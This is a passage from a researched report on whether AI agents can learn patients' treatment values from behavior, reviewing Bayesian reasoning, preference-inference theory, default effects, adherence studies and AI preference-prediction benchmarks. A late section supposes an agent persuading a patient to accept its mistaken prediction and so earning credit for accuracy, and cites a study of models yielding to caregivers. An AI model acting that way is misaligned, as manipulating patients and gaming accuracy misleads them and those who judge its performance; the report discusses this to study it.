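P(fear | stopped) = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.18 / 0.53 ≈ 0.34

The probability of fear has risen only from 0.30 to 0.34, and forgetting is still the most likely explanation at 0.38. The agent then asks whether bleeding is a worry. A patient who fears bleeding answers "yes, the bleeding worries me" with probability 0.9, and the others say so with probability 0.1. If the answer is yes:

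P(fear | stopped, "yes") = (0.34 × 0.9) / (0.34 × 0.9 + 0.66 × 0.1) ≈ 0.82

| Main difficulty | At first | After the patient stops | After the answer "yes" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fear of bleeding | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.82 |
| Cost | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Forgetting | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.10 |

A "no" would have been just as useful, because it would have lowered the probability of fear to about 0.05.

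Asking the question is much more informative than observing that the patient stopped the drug, because a fearful patient is nine times as likely as the others to answer "yes" but only 1.2 times as likely to stop the drug. The agent would need to observe about twelve separate acts, each as informative as stopping the drug, to learn as much as it did from that one answer (1.2<sup>12</sup> ≈ 9).

The acts would have to be independent, though, and those in health records seldom are. Once a patient stops a drug and misses one refill, the next nine missed refills follow almost automatically, whatever the reason for stopping. Software that counted all ten as independent evidence would raise the probability of fear to 0.73, even though the last nine add almost no information.

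Some behavior is more informative than a missed refill. If a fearful patient had a 0.5 chance of searching for "warfarin brain bleed" and other patients had a 0.1 chance, finding that search would raise the probability that the patient is fearful from 0.34 to 0.72. An agent should look for behavior like this, which is much more likely under one explanation than under the others.

Answers can also be less informative than in the example. If the agent asked, "You're worried about the bleeding, aren't you?", patients with other difficulties might agree 40% of the time out of politeness or embarrassment about money. A "yes" would then raise the probability of fear only to 0.54. These numbers are invented, and developers would have to estimate real ones, for instance by asking a sample of patients, soon after they stopped a drug, why they stopped.

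### Why a longer record may not help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of behavioral data is enough on its own to settle what a person values.

They divide the explanation of a person's behavior into two parts. One is the reward R, which stands for what the person values. The other is the "planner" p, which turns those values into actions and includes all the person's biases, lapses and errors. If π is everything the person would do in every situation, then:

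p(R) = π

An observer who sees a person's behavior π and wants to infer their values R also doesn't know the planner p, which turns values into behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any π and any R, some planner produces π from R, because a planner can produce π whatever the values are. So if nothing limits how irrational a person might be, their behavior is consistent with every possible set of values.

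The usual remedy in science is to prefer simpler explanations. The main result of the paper is that this doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and they identify three explanations that are about as simple as any can be. For the patient who stopped the blood thinner, they would run roughly as follows:

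- The patient values nothing, and stopping is just what this patient does.
- The patient values doing exactly what the patient did, and does it perfectly.
- The patient hates doing exactly that, and always picks the worst available action.

Every explanation of a patient's behavior also has an opposite that is about as simple. A patient who fears bleeding and tries clumsily to avoid it could behave the same way as one who wants to bleed but whose mistakes lead away from it. An agent that chose the wrong explanation would use its skill to bring about what the patient wants to avoid.

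The data don't rule out these explanations, but any doctor would reject them because of assumptions about people, for example that they seldom want to bleed and usually act in their own interest. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and argue that an agent must have some too. They note that people often agree about what others want, so people must already share such assumptions.

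Despite this result, it may still be possible to learn a good deal about values from behavior under suitable assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann write that the result is "no reason for despair" and hope that a few minimal assumptions, with enough data, will suffice. Parts of their argument are also less firm than the one-line proof. The simplicity result depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, and the claim that sensible explanations are more complicated than the absurd ones is a conjecture, which they support with mostly qualitative arguments.

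The result does not limit how well an agent can predict behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π and can predict every action perfectly, and they show that even this observer cannot work out R. An agent might therefore correctly forecast every refill that a patient will miss without knowing whether the patient is frightened, broke or forgetful. The accuracy of these forecasts is not evidence that the agent understands the patient's values.

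Interpreting a patient's answer to a question also requires assumptions, since speech is behavior too. A patient could say "yes" and mean "no". The blood thinner calculation relied on the assumption that fearful patients usually admit their fear and that others seldom claim to be afraid. This seems much safer than assuming that people stop taking drugs only for good reasons.

In practice, the absurd explanations matter less than sensible ones that predict the same acts, like the physical therapy patient's lack of a car. Armstrong and Mindermann also warn about the common assumption that people's mistakes are random. Real mistakes are often systematic, and a model built on that assumption will treat a repeated mistake as evidence of what the person wants. Some evidence supports each of the usual causes of such errors.

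### False beliefs

Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023), in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, asked 1,469 Swiss adults aged 58 and over whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. They also asked how likely a 70-year-old in Switzerland is to leave hospital alive after resuscitation outside a hospital. The true figure is below 8%. Only 9.3% of respondents chose the correct range, 0 to 25%, and even that range includes estimates three times the true figure.

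Overall, 65.2% of respondents wanted resuscitation. After adjustment for age, health, education and other characteristics, those who chose the correct range were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse it than other respondents. If the belief caused this whole difference, correcting everyone's belief would lower the share who want resuscitation from 65% to roughly 49%.

The survey can't show that the belief was the cause, because people who had already decided against resuscitation may have read more about it. But the randomized trials of videos and scripts about CPR support that explanation. Meier and colleagues also warn that their question offered no alternative, such as comfort-focused care, so some people may have said yes because refusing sounded like being abandoned.

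A simple model shows how far a patient's false belief could mislead an agent. In this model, people accept resuscitation if their believed chance of survival, p, times the value they place on surviving, V, is greater than the burden they expect, C. If someone accepts it, V must be greater than C / p, which is about 1.7 times C if they believe that p is 60%. An agent that assumed the person knew the true figure of about 8% would conclude that V was more than about 12.5 times C, and might recommend very burdensome treatments to someone with ordinary feelings about them.

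Refusals can be misleading too. *The management of non-valvular atrial fibrillation (NVAF) in Australian general practice* describes a test of a decision tool in which significantly more patients favored warfarin when the tool hid the drug's name. The benefits and risks were presumably the same either way, so some of those who rejected warfarin by name were probably reacting to its reputation. An agent that saw only a refused prescription could not tell whether the patient disliked the bleeding risk or the name. In another study it describes, patients thought warfarin worthwhile if it prevented 1.8 strokes per 100 people over two years, while physicians wanted an average of 2.5. These patients accepted the drug for a smaller benefit than their physicians did, unlike the wary elderly patients whom Mulley and colleagues describe.

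### Defaults

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. In *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) tested how much defaults influence end-of-life decisions. They gave 132 patients with incurable lung or chest disease one of three versions of an advance directive, a legal document that records what care someone wants if they can no longer decide. One version had comfort-oriented care already marked with an X, another had life-extending care marked, and the standard version had nothing marked. Patients could cross out the marked option and choose another. The documents were legally valid, so the patients were making real choices.

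*Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020) reports a larger trial with the same three versions, in which 264 patients returned valid forms.

| Version of the form | Chose comfort, 2013 trial | Chose comfort, 2020 trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comfort marked in advance | 77% | 63.5% |
| Nothing marked | 61% | 49.5% |
| Life extension marked in advance | 43% | 37.5% |

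Patients were randomly assigned to the forms, so each group should have had about the same values. In the earlier trial, the form also affected decisions about specific treatments. For example, 54% of patients declined a feeding tube when the form had refusal marked, compared with 26% when it had acceptance marked.

Halpern and colleagues suggest that patients may not hold deep-seated preferences about such care. This seems true of some patients but not all. In the earlier trial, 43% chose comfort against the default, and 23% rejected comfort when the form had it marked. If marking an option never puts anyone off, these patients would have made the same choice on any form, and the other 34% would have chosen whichever option was marked. By the same reasoning, the default determined the choice of about 26% of patients in the later trial.

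An agent should therefore learn much more when a user overrides a default than when the user accepts it. Of the patients who kept the pre-marked comfort option, about 44% in the earlier trial and 41% in the later one would have chosen differently if life extension had been marked instead. On the same assumption, patients who crossed out life extension and chose comfort would have chosen comfort on either form. Most software records only the final setting, so the agent would also need to know which option was the default.

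After patients returned their forms in the earlier trial, an investigator told them about the defaults, read their choices back and asked if they wanted to change anything. Only 2 of 95 wanted to reconsider. One changed only who would make decisions for them, and the other never sent back a new form. The patients may have been happy with the choices the form had suggested, but keeping those choices was also a kind of default, because changing one meant completing a new document with two witnesses or a notary.

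Ye, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Structuring healthcare advance directives*, ran a similar experiment with 179 people in China who had advanced cancer, though their answers did not affect their treatment. When the form already had comfort marked, 32.6% chose it, compared with 16.3% when the form listed comfort first but left it unmarked. Ye and colleagues conclude that these patients had no deep preferences, but nearly a third of those whose form had comfort marked still chose life extension, so some evidently did have firm views. The exact figures are also doubtful. When nothing was marked, 58.1% chose life extension if comfort was listed first and 37.2% if life extension was listed first, the opposite of what we would expect if people favored the first option. With about 43 patients in each group, much of this difference may be due to chance.

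### Missed doses

Patients decide at home whether to take their medicine. *Understanding rational non-adherence to medications*, a discrete choice experiment from Australia, argues that some skip it as a rational response to features of the treatment, such as its price and how often they must take it. On this view, missed doses are evidence of what patients value.

In *Therapeutic non-adherence*, Lamiraud and Geoffard (2007) used this idea to compare two HIV drug combinations in a French randomized trial. They assumed that patients take a dose if they judge that its benefit outweighs its burdens. Under this assumption, if two treatments are about equally effective and toxic, the one patients take more consistently must be less burdensome to them. Lamiraud and Geoffard conclude that doctors should favor that treatment.

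The trial's clinicians were tempted to draw the opposite conclusion from the same data and favor the treatment that patients skipped more often, according to a passage quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Therapeutic non-adherence* (2007). If that treatment worked as well as the other despite the missed doses, it might work better once patients took it properly. The two sides disagreed about whether to treat a missed dose as a choice to respect or a problem to fix.

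Lamiraud and Geoffard did not test whether the missed doses were rational choices. *Therapeutic non adherence* (2006), an earlier version of the paper, states in its French summary that the model assumes they were. Their inference is still safer than an agent's would be, because randomization spreads forgetful patients about evenly between the two treatments. A difference in adherence therefore probably comes from the treatments, although one may just have been easier to remember. An agent that sees one user miss doses of one drug has no such comparison. Lamiraud and Geoffard also found that patients' valuations depended substantially on unobserved personal characteristics and changed during treatment.

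A patient can miss doses for several reasons. In group interviews for *Self-Efficacy and Adherence Behaviors in Rheumatoid Arthritis Patients*, most participants described taking their drugs for long periods with occasional lapses. One person forgot when there was no pain. Another took a painkiller every day until it caused dizziness, then stopped on purpose. A pharmacy record would show both as a gap, but only the second is evidence about side effects. Many participants also expressed guilt and frustration about their lapses, which suggests that the lapses went against their values.

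Cost can also look like a preference. *Type 2 diabetic patients with hypertension*, a Moroccan study of whether such patients prefer treating their diabetes or their hypertension, found that they neglected their blood pressure drugs more. The first cause it lists for missed treatment is cost, followed by the large number of drugs, the lack of general health coverage and poor information. An agent that saw only the missed treatment might conclude instead that the patients cared less about high blood pressure.

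Taking every dose is also ambiguous evidence of a patient's values. *L'intentionnalité dans l'observance aux traitement*, a French analysis, argues that patients can take their tablets out of habit, without forming any intention. *Intentionality in adherence to long-term therapies* (2021), a survey of 3,001 people in France with conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure, likewise separates people who choose not to follow a prescription from those who forget or lack a routine. An agent could tell these two groups apart by asking one question, such as "Did you mean to stop?"

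### Access and other people's decisions

A patient can choose only from the options available. *Stated patient preferences for overnight at-home diagnostic assessment of sleep disorders* notes that researchers can use revealed preference only for treatments and tests that patients can get. If an insurer doesn't cover a drug, its absence from a patient's record isn't evidence of whether the patient would want it.

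*Do patients' preferences prevail in hospital selection?* (Salampessy, Ikkersheim and colleagues, 2022) compared survey answers with insurance claims for the same Dutch patients, 631 with breast cancer and 1,109 with cataracts. This appears to be the study in which far fewer patients with breast cancer chose a high-quality hospital than a model had predicted. In the survey, patients cared most about surgical results. Those with breast cancer were willing to wait about 39 days longer for the best results on offer instead of the worst. In the claims data, travel distance was by far the most important factor in explaining where patients went (85.5% for breast cancer and 95.5% for cataracts).

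An agent with only the claims would conclude that these patients cared about little except a short trip. Yet about 70% of the patients with breast cancer said their family doctor had given them no information about clinical quality, and 45% said the doctor had recommended the hospital. Many may have gone to the nearest hospital without knowing that another had better results. Patients may also have overstated their concern for quality in the survey, or found on the day that a long journey mattered more than they had expected.

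The choice of treatment may even be mostly the physician's. Scherr, Fagerlin and colleagues (2017), in *Physician Recommendations Trump Patient Preferences in Prostate Cancer Treatment Decisions*, followed American veterans with early prostate cancer, for whom surgery, radiation and active surveillance were all reasonable. Surveillance means monitoring the cancer and treating it only if necessary. It spares men the sexual and urinary problems that treatment can cause, but they have to live with an untreated cancer. The men read a decision aid and said which treatments interested them before they saw a urologist. The researchers later checked which treatment 211 of them had received.

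The men's initial preferences had no detectable relationship with their treatment (p = 0.80), but the urologists' recommendations were very strongly related to it. Of the men whose urologist recommended surgery or radiation, 82% had it (97 of 118), compared with 5% of those whose urologist recommended surveillance (2 of 37). The recommendations depended heavily on the patient's age and how aggressive the tumor looked, and were unrelated to his preferences. Urologists discussed the patient's interest in sex in fewer than 15% of appointments.

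So an agent that inferred these men's values from their medical records would mostly have learned their urologists' opinions. The result may be extreme, because most of the urologists were still in training and the men stated their preferences before they knew they had cancer. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons once they heard the diagnosis. Treatment can match initial preferences much more closely, as it did for the women choosing between lumpectomy and mastectomy.

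A later study of prostate cancer measured the values behind the preferences and had a similar result. Urology Times' *Study shows physician recommendations drive prostate cancer treatment decisions* reports that Saigal and colleagues (2024) used a decision aid to sort 250 men into three groups. One group worried most about recovery time, another cared more about living longer and avoiding complications of radiation, and the third had balanced concerns. The treatment a man chose was associated with his physician's recommendation but not with his group. Because the men were satisfied and felt little conflict about their decisions, the researchers think physicians may have taken their preferences into account in ways the software did not record.

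### The missing test

No published study seems to have inferred patients' treatment values from their behavior alone and then checked the results against what the same patients said they valued once they were well informed. Erkin and colleagues came closest to the first step by inferring one patient's values from the timing of a transplant, but they reported no comparison with the patient's own account. Scherr and colleagues and Saigal and colleagues asked patients about their values first and looked at their treatment afterward. In both studies, the treatment would have been a poor guide to what patients said they valued. Both involved a single decision about prostate cancer, so they can't show how much an agent might learn from thousands of messages, searches and purchases.

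A researcher could run the missing test with people who will soon face a preference-sensitive decision and agree to share their accounts. The agent would record its inferences from their past behavior before anyone asked them about their values. The participants would then use a decision aid and complete two different values exercises, ideally before a doctor recommended anything. *Patient preferences for drug therapy in inflammatory arthritis*, a plan for a literature review, applies part of this standard by counting choices as revealed preferences only if patients made them after seeing a decision aid.

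The researcher should also ask participants to explain a random sample of their own missed doses, canceled visits and searches. Their explanations would replace the invented probabilities in the blood thinner example with real ones, and would show which traces are informative enough to collect. If participants turned out to cancel visits mostly because of transport problems, for example, an agent could stop treating cancellations as evidence of values and offer to book a ride.

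## How well AI systems have predicted patients' choices

Researchers have tested several AI systems on questionnaire answers and practice choices, but apparently none on everyday behavior alone. The best systems predicted between about 70% and 82% of answers correctly. A system can achieve much of that accuracy by knowing what people in general prefer, and only one of the studies allows a rough estimate of how accurate it would be to always give the most common answer. In that study, the best model was about five percentage points more accurate than that.

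The original preference predictors relied on facts about groups. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* gives the example of a young woman in a coma. A predictor might find that most women of similar age and background would not want tube feeding to continue in her condition. A personalized preference predictor also uses data about the individual patient. *Patient preference predictors revisited* describes a "race" to build ever more personal predictors, on the hypothesis that more detailed data and AI will bring predictions closer to what patients want. It also notes that 18 years after preference predictors were first proposed, none was in clinical use.

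### Predicting from survey answers

Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of older people. Their models predicted whether each person would want CPR if their heart or breathing stopped. Code & Cure's *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a podcast episode in which an AI researcher and an emergency physician discuss the paper, describes what each model used:

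- The simple model used demographic facts such as age, sex and whether the person had children.
- The clinical model added health information, such as medical conditions, body mass index and vaccinations.
- The personalized model added answers about values and personality, such as how important it was not to be a burden or die alone, and how often the person prayed.

Starke and colleagues reached an accuracy of 70.6%, measured by fivefold cross-validation. They trained a model on four fifths of the participants, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every fifth had served as the test. The score therefore reflects predictions about people whose answers were not used to train the model.

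All three models were more accurate than the participants' partners, who were right about 58% of the time, as the hosts of Code & Cure recall the figure. About 800 participants had a partner in the study. The best model beat the partners by roughly 13 points. Meier and colleagues found that 65.2% of older Swiss adults wanted resuscitation, very likely in the same round of the same survey. If a similar share of participants in the prediction study wanted it, a program that answered "yes" for everyone would also have beaten the partners, and the best model would have been correct for only five more people in every hundred than that program. The exact margin is uncertain because Meier and colleagues analyzed a somewhat smaller sample and weighted it to represent the Swiss population.

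The 58% score may also understate how much the partners knew. Many of them answered "don't know", and the score depends on how the researchers treated those answers. If 18% of partners gave that answer and it was counted as an error, the partners who guessed would have been right 58 / 82 = 71% of the time, as often as the best model. The podcast's hosts suggest using a model only when a partner still doesn't know after the couple has talked about the subject. To test this, researchers would need to measure the model's accuracy for those patients in particular, whose choices may be the hardest to predict.

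According to the podcast, demographic facts such as age and sex predicted people's answers better than their values or medical histories did. This is some evidence against the hypothesis behind the comparison, although the personalized model still seems to have scored highest. A model that relies mainly on age and sex would make nearly the same prediction for two 80-year-old women, even if one had always said she wanted every possible treatment and the other had always dreaded hospitals.

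The clinical model also came the closest of any in these studies to using behavior, because it included vaccinations and colon cancer screening, which are actions rather than stated opinions. But the researchers obtained their data from interviews and questionnaires, not from an account that an agent could read. Whether someone had a flu shot may also depend more on their doctor, or on their trust in medicine, than on whether they would want CPR.

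A model that predicted these people's answers perfectly could still be wrong about what they would want if fully informed. Most respondents in the study by Meier and colleagues overestimated the chance of surviving CPR, and a model trained on such answers would reproduce the effects of that mistake along with the respondents' preferences.

### Predicting from earlier choices

A discrete choice experiment gives an AI more specific evidence, because each answer shows what a person would give up to get something else. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, could use a few of these answers to predict another. In each question, a patient chose between two donor kidneys that differed in how long they would work normally, how long they would then work poorly, and how long the patient would wait for the transplant.

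There were 605 patients with six choices each. The researchers hid one choice and showed GPT-4 one, three or five of the others.

| Earlier choices shown | Correct predictions | 95% confidence interval | GPT-4's average stated confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75.5% | 72.0% to 78.8% | 75.6 out of 100 |
| 3 | 78.2% | 74.7% to 81.3% | About 79 |
| 5 | 80.0% | 76.7% to 83.0% | About 79 |

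GPT-4 scored 75.5% with only one earlier choice from each patient, which is surprising because one choice reveals little about how a person weighs three features against each other. The score probably came mostly from preferences that nearly everyone shares, such as wanting a kidney that works for longer and arrives sooner. When one option is plainly better on most features, a predictor can be right without knowing anything about the patient. Four more choices raised the score by 4.5 points, or about 27 of the 605 patients, and this increase is a better measure of what GPT-4 learned about individuals.

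GPT-4's average confidence was close to its accuracy, but this could also happen if it reported 79 for every patient, which would not help an agent decide when to ask. Cheng and colleagues say that calibration needs further work. They also refined the prompt because GPT-4 at first made predictions for the wrong questions. If they refined it on the same patients used in the final test, the scores may be slightly too high.

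In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, a study of cancer treatment, the same team (Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues) had much less success with five choices. They gave GPT-4 choices from 50 patients who had each answered 48 questions about treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost to the patient. With five earlier choices, GPT-4 was right 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. With ten it reached 64%, and after that more examples brought little improvement. Given 28 choices and asked to predict the other 20, it averaged 70.5% when the 28 questions were the same for every patient and 69.9% when they were selected at random.

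With the same number of examples, the same model scored 80% on the kidney questions and 53% on the cancer treatment questions. The cancer questions had four features instead of three, and perhaps fewer of them had an obvious answer. GPT-4 did better on the cancer questions when the options differed more clearly, which fits this explanation. A developer can't conclude from the kidney study that five questions are enough to learn a patient's values. The number will depend on the decision, and patients are likely to most need an agent to understand their values when the decision is close.

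### What synthetic patients can show

The 605 kidney patients and 50 cancer patients in the two studies were synthetic, and a computer generated their choices. Real patients had answered the original surveys, but neither study had GPT-4 predict what those patients chose.

For the kidney study, the researchers used a mixed-logit model, an extension of the logit formula that allows different people to have different weights. Such a model produces synthetic patients roughly as follows:

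1. Researchers fit the model to real patients' answers. This gives an average weight for each feature and an estimate of how widely the weights vary between people.
2. For each synthetic patient, a computer draws a set of weights at random from that range. One might consider a year of good kidney function worth a long wait, and another might not.
3. For each question, the logit formula turns the patient's weights into a probability of choosing each option.
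4. The computer picks an answer at random according to that probability.

A synthetic patient therefore follows the formula in every question. Real patients can get tired, misread a question, or care about something the survey left out, such as who the donor was. Synthetic patients do none of this unless the fitted model includes it. When GPT-4 predicts their choices, its score partly measures how well it can infer the statistical model from the choices it generated, which is a simpler task than understanding a real patient.

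The random step also limits how accurate any prediction can be. The best prediction for a synthetic patient is the more probable answer, which is right only as often as the computer picks it. In the earlier example of a patient choosing between longer life and less fatigue, the formula gave treatment B a probability of 55%, so even a predictor that knew her exact weights would be wrong 45% of the time. If half the kidney questions had a 95% answer and the other half had a 65% answer, GPT-4's 80% would match the expected score of a predictor with perfect knowledge. If nearly all the questions had a 95% answer, 80% would be a poor result.

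This makes it hard to say whether the scores would be higher or lower with real patients. Their lapses might make them less predictable than the formula, but their weights may also be correlated in ways that help a predictor. For instance, people who hate waiting might also care less about the distant future. If the computer drew each weight independently, its weights would lack these patterns.

Researchers know the true weights of synthetic patients, unlike those of real ones, so they could calculate the highest possible accuracy exactly and report how close GPT-4 came to it. They could also calculate the equivalent of a base rate, which is how often a predictor would be right using only the average weights. The published abstracts of the two studies give neither figure. With both, readers could tell how much of the 80% accuracy came from knowing the individual, how much came from knowing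 people in general, and how much of the remaining 20% no predictor could have gotten right.

In the kidney study, GPT-4's summary of the types of patient did agree with the groups identified in the original survey. An agent might use such a summary to decide what to ask a user before it can tell which type they are. But researchers would also need to check this with real patients, because the study's synthetic patients inherited the original survey's patterns.

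### Predicting from dilemmas and free text

Thiha and colleagues (2026) used dilemmas and free text to compare an AI with surrogates in a small study of 12 patient-surrogate pairs. The AI predicted 81.7% of the patients' choices, the surrogates predicted 55.0%, and surrogates with the AI's help predicted 61.7%.

These percentages exactly match 49, 33 and 37 correct predictions out of 60, so the study probably used 60 decisions, five for each patient. The decisions are unlikely to be independent, because a patient who refuses treatment in one dilemma will often refuse it in the next, and a predictor that misjudges that patient may get several decisions wrong. If they were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 70% to 89% for the AI, 42% to 67% for surrogates alone, and 49% to 73% for surrogates with help. With moderate correlation between a patient's answers, the 60 decisions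 might provide only as much information as 27 independent ones, which would widen the intervals to about 64% to 92% for the AI and 37% to 72% for surrogates alone.

The AI predicted 16 more decisions correctly than the surrogates did. That difference still seems too large to attribute to chance, but its size is very uncertain. With the AI's help, the surrogates predicted only four more decisions correctly, which could easily be chance. They would have scored 81.7% by copying the AI, so they must have rejected at least 12 of its correct predictions. A more accurate predictor may do little for patients if surrogates can't tell when its predictions are right.

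Always predicting the most common answer to each dilemma might also have done well. If 10 of the 12 patients gave the same answer to each dilemma, this method would be right 83% of the time.

NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement for an early prototype. Participants said whether they agreed after reading the AI's recommendation and reasons, so this figure is not comparable to accuracy scores.

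### Predicting who people think should get a kidney

The most informative data on learning from real people's choices come from *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), which studied moral judgments about which of two strangers should receive a donated kidney. The strangers differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Participants were not judging their own care, and someone who would give a kidney to the younger stranger might still want every treatment at 85. But each participant made 40 choices, so the researchers could train models on the first 30 and test them on the last 10.

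Before fine-tuning, four open language models correctly predicted between 54% and 58% of the 132 participants' choices. Including a few of a person's earlier choices in a language model's prompt, which is the easiest way for an assistant to use them, barely helped. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's internal parameters using examples, raised the four models' scores to between 69% and 77%. The examples were 3,960 choices from all the participants together.

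Much simpler models did at least as well. A decision tree, which sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no rules, was right 78% of the time, and a small neural network was right 77% of the time. A simple model fitted to each person separately was right 82% of the time. If the 82% figure comes from comparable choices, modeling people individually rather than as a group raised accuracy by four or five percentage points, about as much as four extra choices did for the synthetic kidney patients.

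Even an agent that isn't good at predicting patients' choices could run a small statistical model on a user's past choices rather than interpret them itself. It could then use language only to ask the questions and explain the result. The statistical model would also produce a probability that developers could check for calibration.

Even 82% may not be far above what a fixed rule would achieve. In a separate set of 14 dilemmas, only 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority, so a rule that always predicted the majority's choice would have been right about 83% of the time without any information about the person. Those dilemmas were probably easier, since in nine of them the strangers differed in just one respect, so 83% isn't the base rate for the 40 choices.

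The researchers also let people decline to choose by adding an option to flip a coin. The fine-tuned models' accuracy fell to between 56% and 66%, and the two simple models trained on everyone fell to 64% and 67%. Some drop is natural with three possible answers instead of two, but the fine-tuned models were also poor at recognizing indecision. When they predicted a coin flip, the person had made a choice more than 60% of the time, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person did opt for the coin flip. An agent with the same weakness would do badly with undecided patients, such as the quarter of outpatients in the study by Modes and colleagues who were unsure of their main goal.

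### How the scores compare

| What the AI used | Whose answers it predicted | Reference answer | AI's accuracy | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demographic, health and values questions | 1,811 Swiss adults (Starke and colleagues) | Whether they said they would want CPR | Up to 70.6% | Fixed guess, about 65%; partners, about 58% |
| One, three or five earlier choices | 605 synthetic kidney patients (Cheng and colleagues) | A hidden choice between two kidneys | 75.5%, 78.2%, 80.0% | No base rate or human score |
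| 28 earlier choices | 50 synthetic cancer patients (Cheng and colleagues) | 20 hidden choices between treatments | About 70% | No base rate or human score |
| Dilemmas and free text | 12 patients (Thiha and colleagues) | Probably 60 choices | 81.7% | Surrogates, 55.0% |
| 30 choices from each participant | 132 people judging strangers (Dickerson and colleagues) | Who should get a kidney | 69% to 77% after fine-tuning | Simple models, 77% to 82% |

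Accuracy scores are a poor basis for ranking these systems because they depend too much on the questions asked. Starke and colleagues, and Cheng and colleagues in the cancer study, conclude that their models do about as well as or better than surrogates typically do, and surrogates average 68% in the main review. By that standard, the population rule of Shalowitz and colleagues would look better than either model, but its 78.5% score came from easier cases. Only the Swiss study and Thiha and colleagues' small comparison tested an AI and surrogates on the same questions about the same people.

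The AI was more accurate in both of those comparisons, but the surrogates did badly, at 58% and 55%. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* calls surrogates no more reliable than chance, which is close to true of these two groups but too harsh in general, given the 68% average. With surrogates this inaccurate, an AI can be "better than the family" and still be wrong about nearly three patients in ten.

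How much the models can improve depends partly on how often people change their answers. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* puts the share of patients who change their end-of-life preferences at about 30%. If 30% of people would answer the Swiss question about CPR differently when asked again, and the changes were all noise, even a perfect predictor would score only between 70% and 82%. The best Swiss model, at 70.6%, might be near its limit or have about 11 points still to gain. The calculation is less useful if people really change their minds, because a predictor with newer information could follow those changes. Settling this would require asking the same participants the same question twice, which would cost little compared with building a model.

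The fitted model determines how consistent the synthetic patients are, so the figure is not direct evidence about real people. Some real patients are much less consistent. In the Kenyan experiment on depression treatment, participants repeated only 57.9% of their choices. If an AI predicted 80% of choices like those, the result would probably reflect a flaw in the test rather than an understanding of the patients' values.

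All these studies scored the AI against what people said about imagined situations or what a computer picked for them, which may differ from what they would want when ill. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures*, a review of models that predict patients' own reports of their health, notes that preferences can change radically with illness. Once patients can no longer communicate, nobody can check what they would want. The models it covers had poor to moderate accuracy, and the most useful input was often a questionnaire the patient had filled in before treatment.

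### Newer models and comparisons with clinicians

The language models with published scores are old by the standards of late 2026. Both studies of synthetic patients used GPT-4, and Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned small open models. A newer model might learn more from ten choices than GPT-4 did, and one that can write and run code could fit a statistical model to a patient's answers by itself. But newer models could not make up for questions that reveal little about the patient, or for patients who answer inconsistently.

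Most research on more recent models has not measured predictive accuracy. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tested how recommendations from GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro respond to a patient's preference already stated in the prompt, so the models had nothing to infer. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) examined conversations in which a caregiver asks an AI for advice about an older person. The models asked about the patient's preferences, or suggested checking them, in only 2.4% of responses in ordinary conversations and 14.1% when the caregiver favored an inferior option. Even a model that could predict preferences well would have little information to base its predictions on if it asked so rarely.

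No published study seems to have compared an AI's predictions with clinicians' guesses about the same patients. Researchers could easily add an AI to a study like that of Modes and colleagues. The AI and the clinician could work from the same visit notes, and the AI could then predict again with the patient's messages or survey answers added, to show how much the extra information helped. Showing that an AI beats the fixed guess would take more patients than showing that it beats the clinicians. If the fixed guess is right 78% of the time and the AI 83%, researchers would need about 500 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

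## Whether an agent acts on the values it knows, and whether it changes them

An agent could know that the man with atrial fibrillation dreads a serious bleed and still recommend warfarin, in which case even a perfect understanding of his values would not help him. An agent could also wrongly conclude that he wants warfarin, persuade him to agree, and get credit for a correct prediction.

Researchers have studied both problems, but only with values that people stated in a sentence, a questionnaire or a practice choice. An agent that inferred values from everyday behavior would also misread some of them, adding to any errors described here.

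### Acknowledging a value without acting on it

*The Value Sensitivity Gap* tested whether a patient's stated values change what a model recommends. It gave GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 two short cases drawn from notes on patients with Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

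Each case came in 13 versions. In one, the patient stated no preferences. Each of the others added a remark from the patient, such as preferring the safest option even if it might help less. The remarks expressed opposing preferences on six concerns: length or quality of life, risk, cost, natural remedies, the burden of treatment, and how much say the patient wanted. Testing four models on every version of each case gave 104 trials.

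The models rated their own recommendations from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). The study's index measures how far a remark moved that rating, as a share of the largest move the scale allows:

index = |rating with the remark − rating without it| / 4

| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average index | Moved in the expected direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.16 | 6 of 8 remarks |
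| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.18 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.13 | 5 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.27 | 8 of 8 |

The last column covers only eight remarks because the other four, such as wanting to hear every option, don't imply more or less aggressive care.

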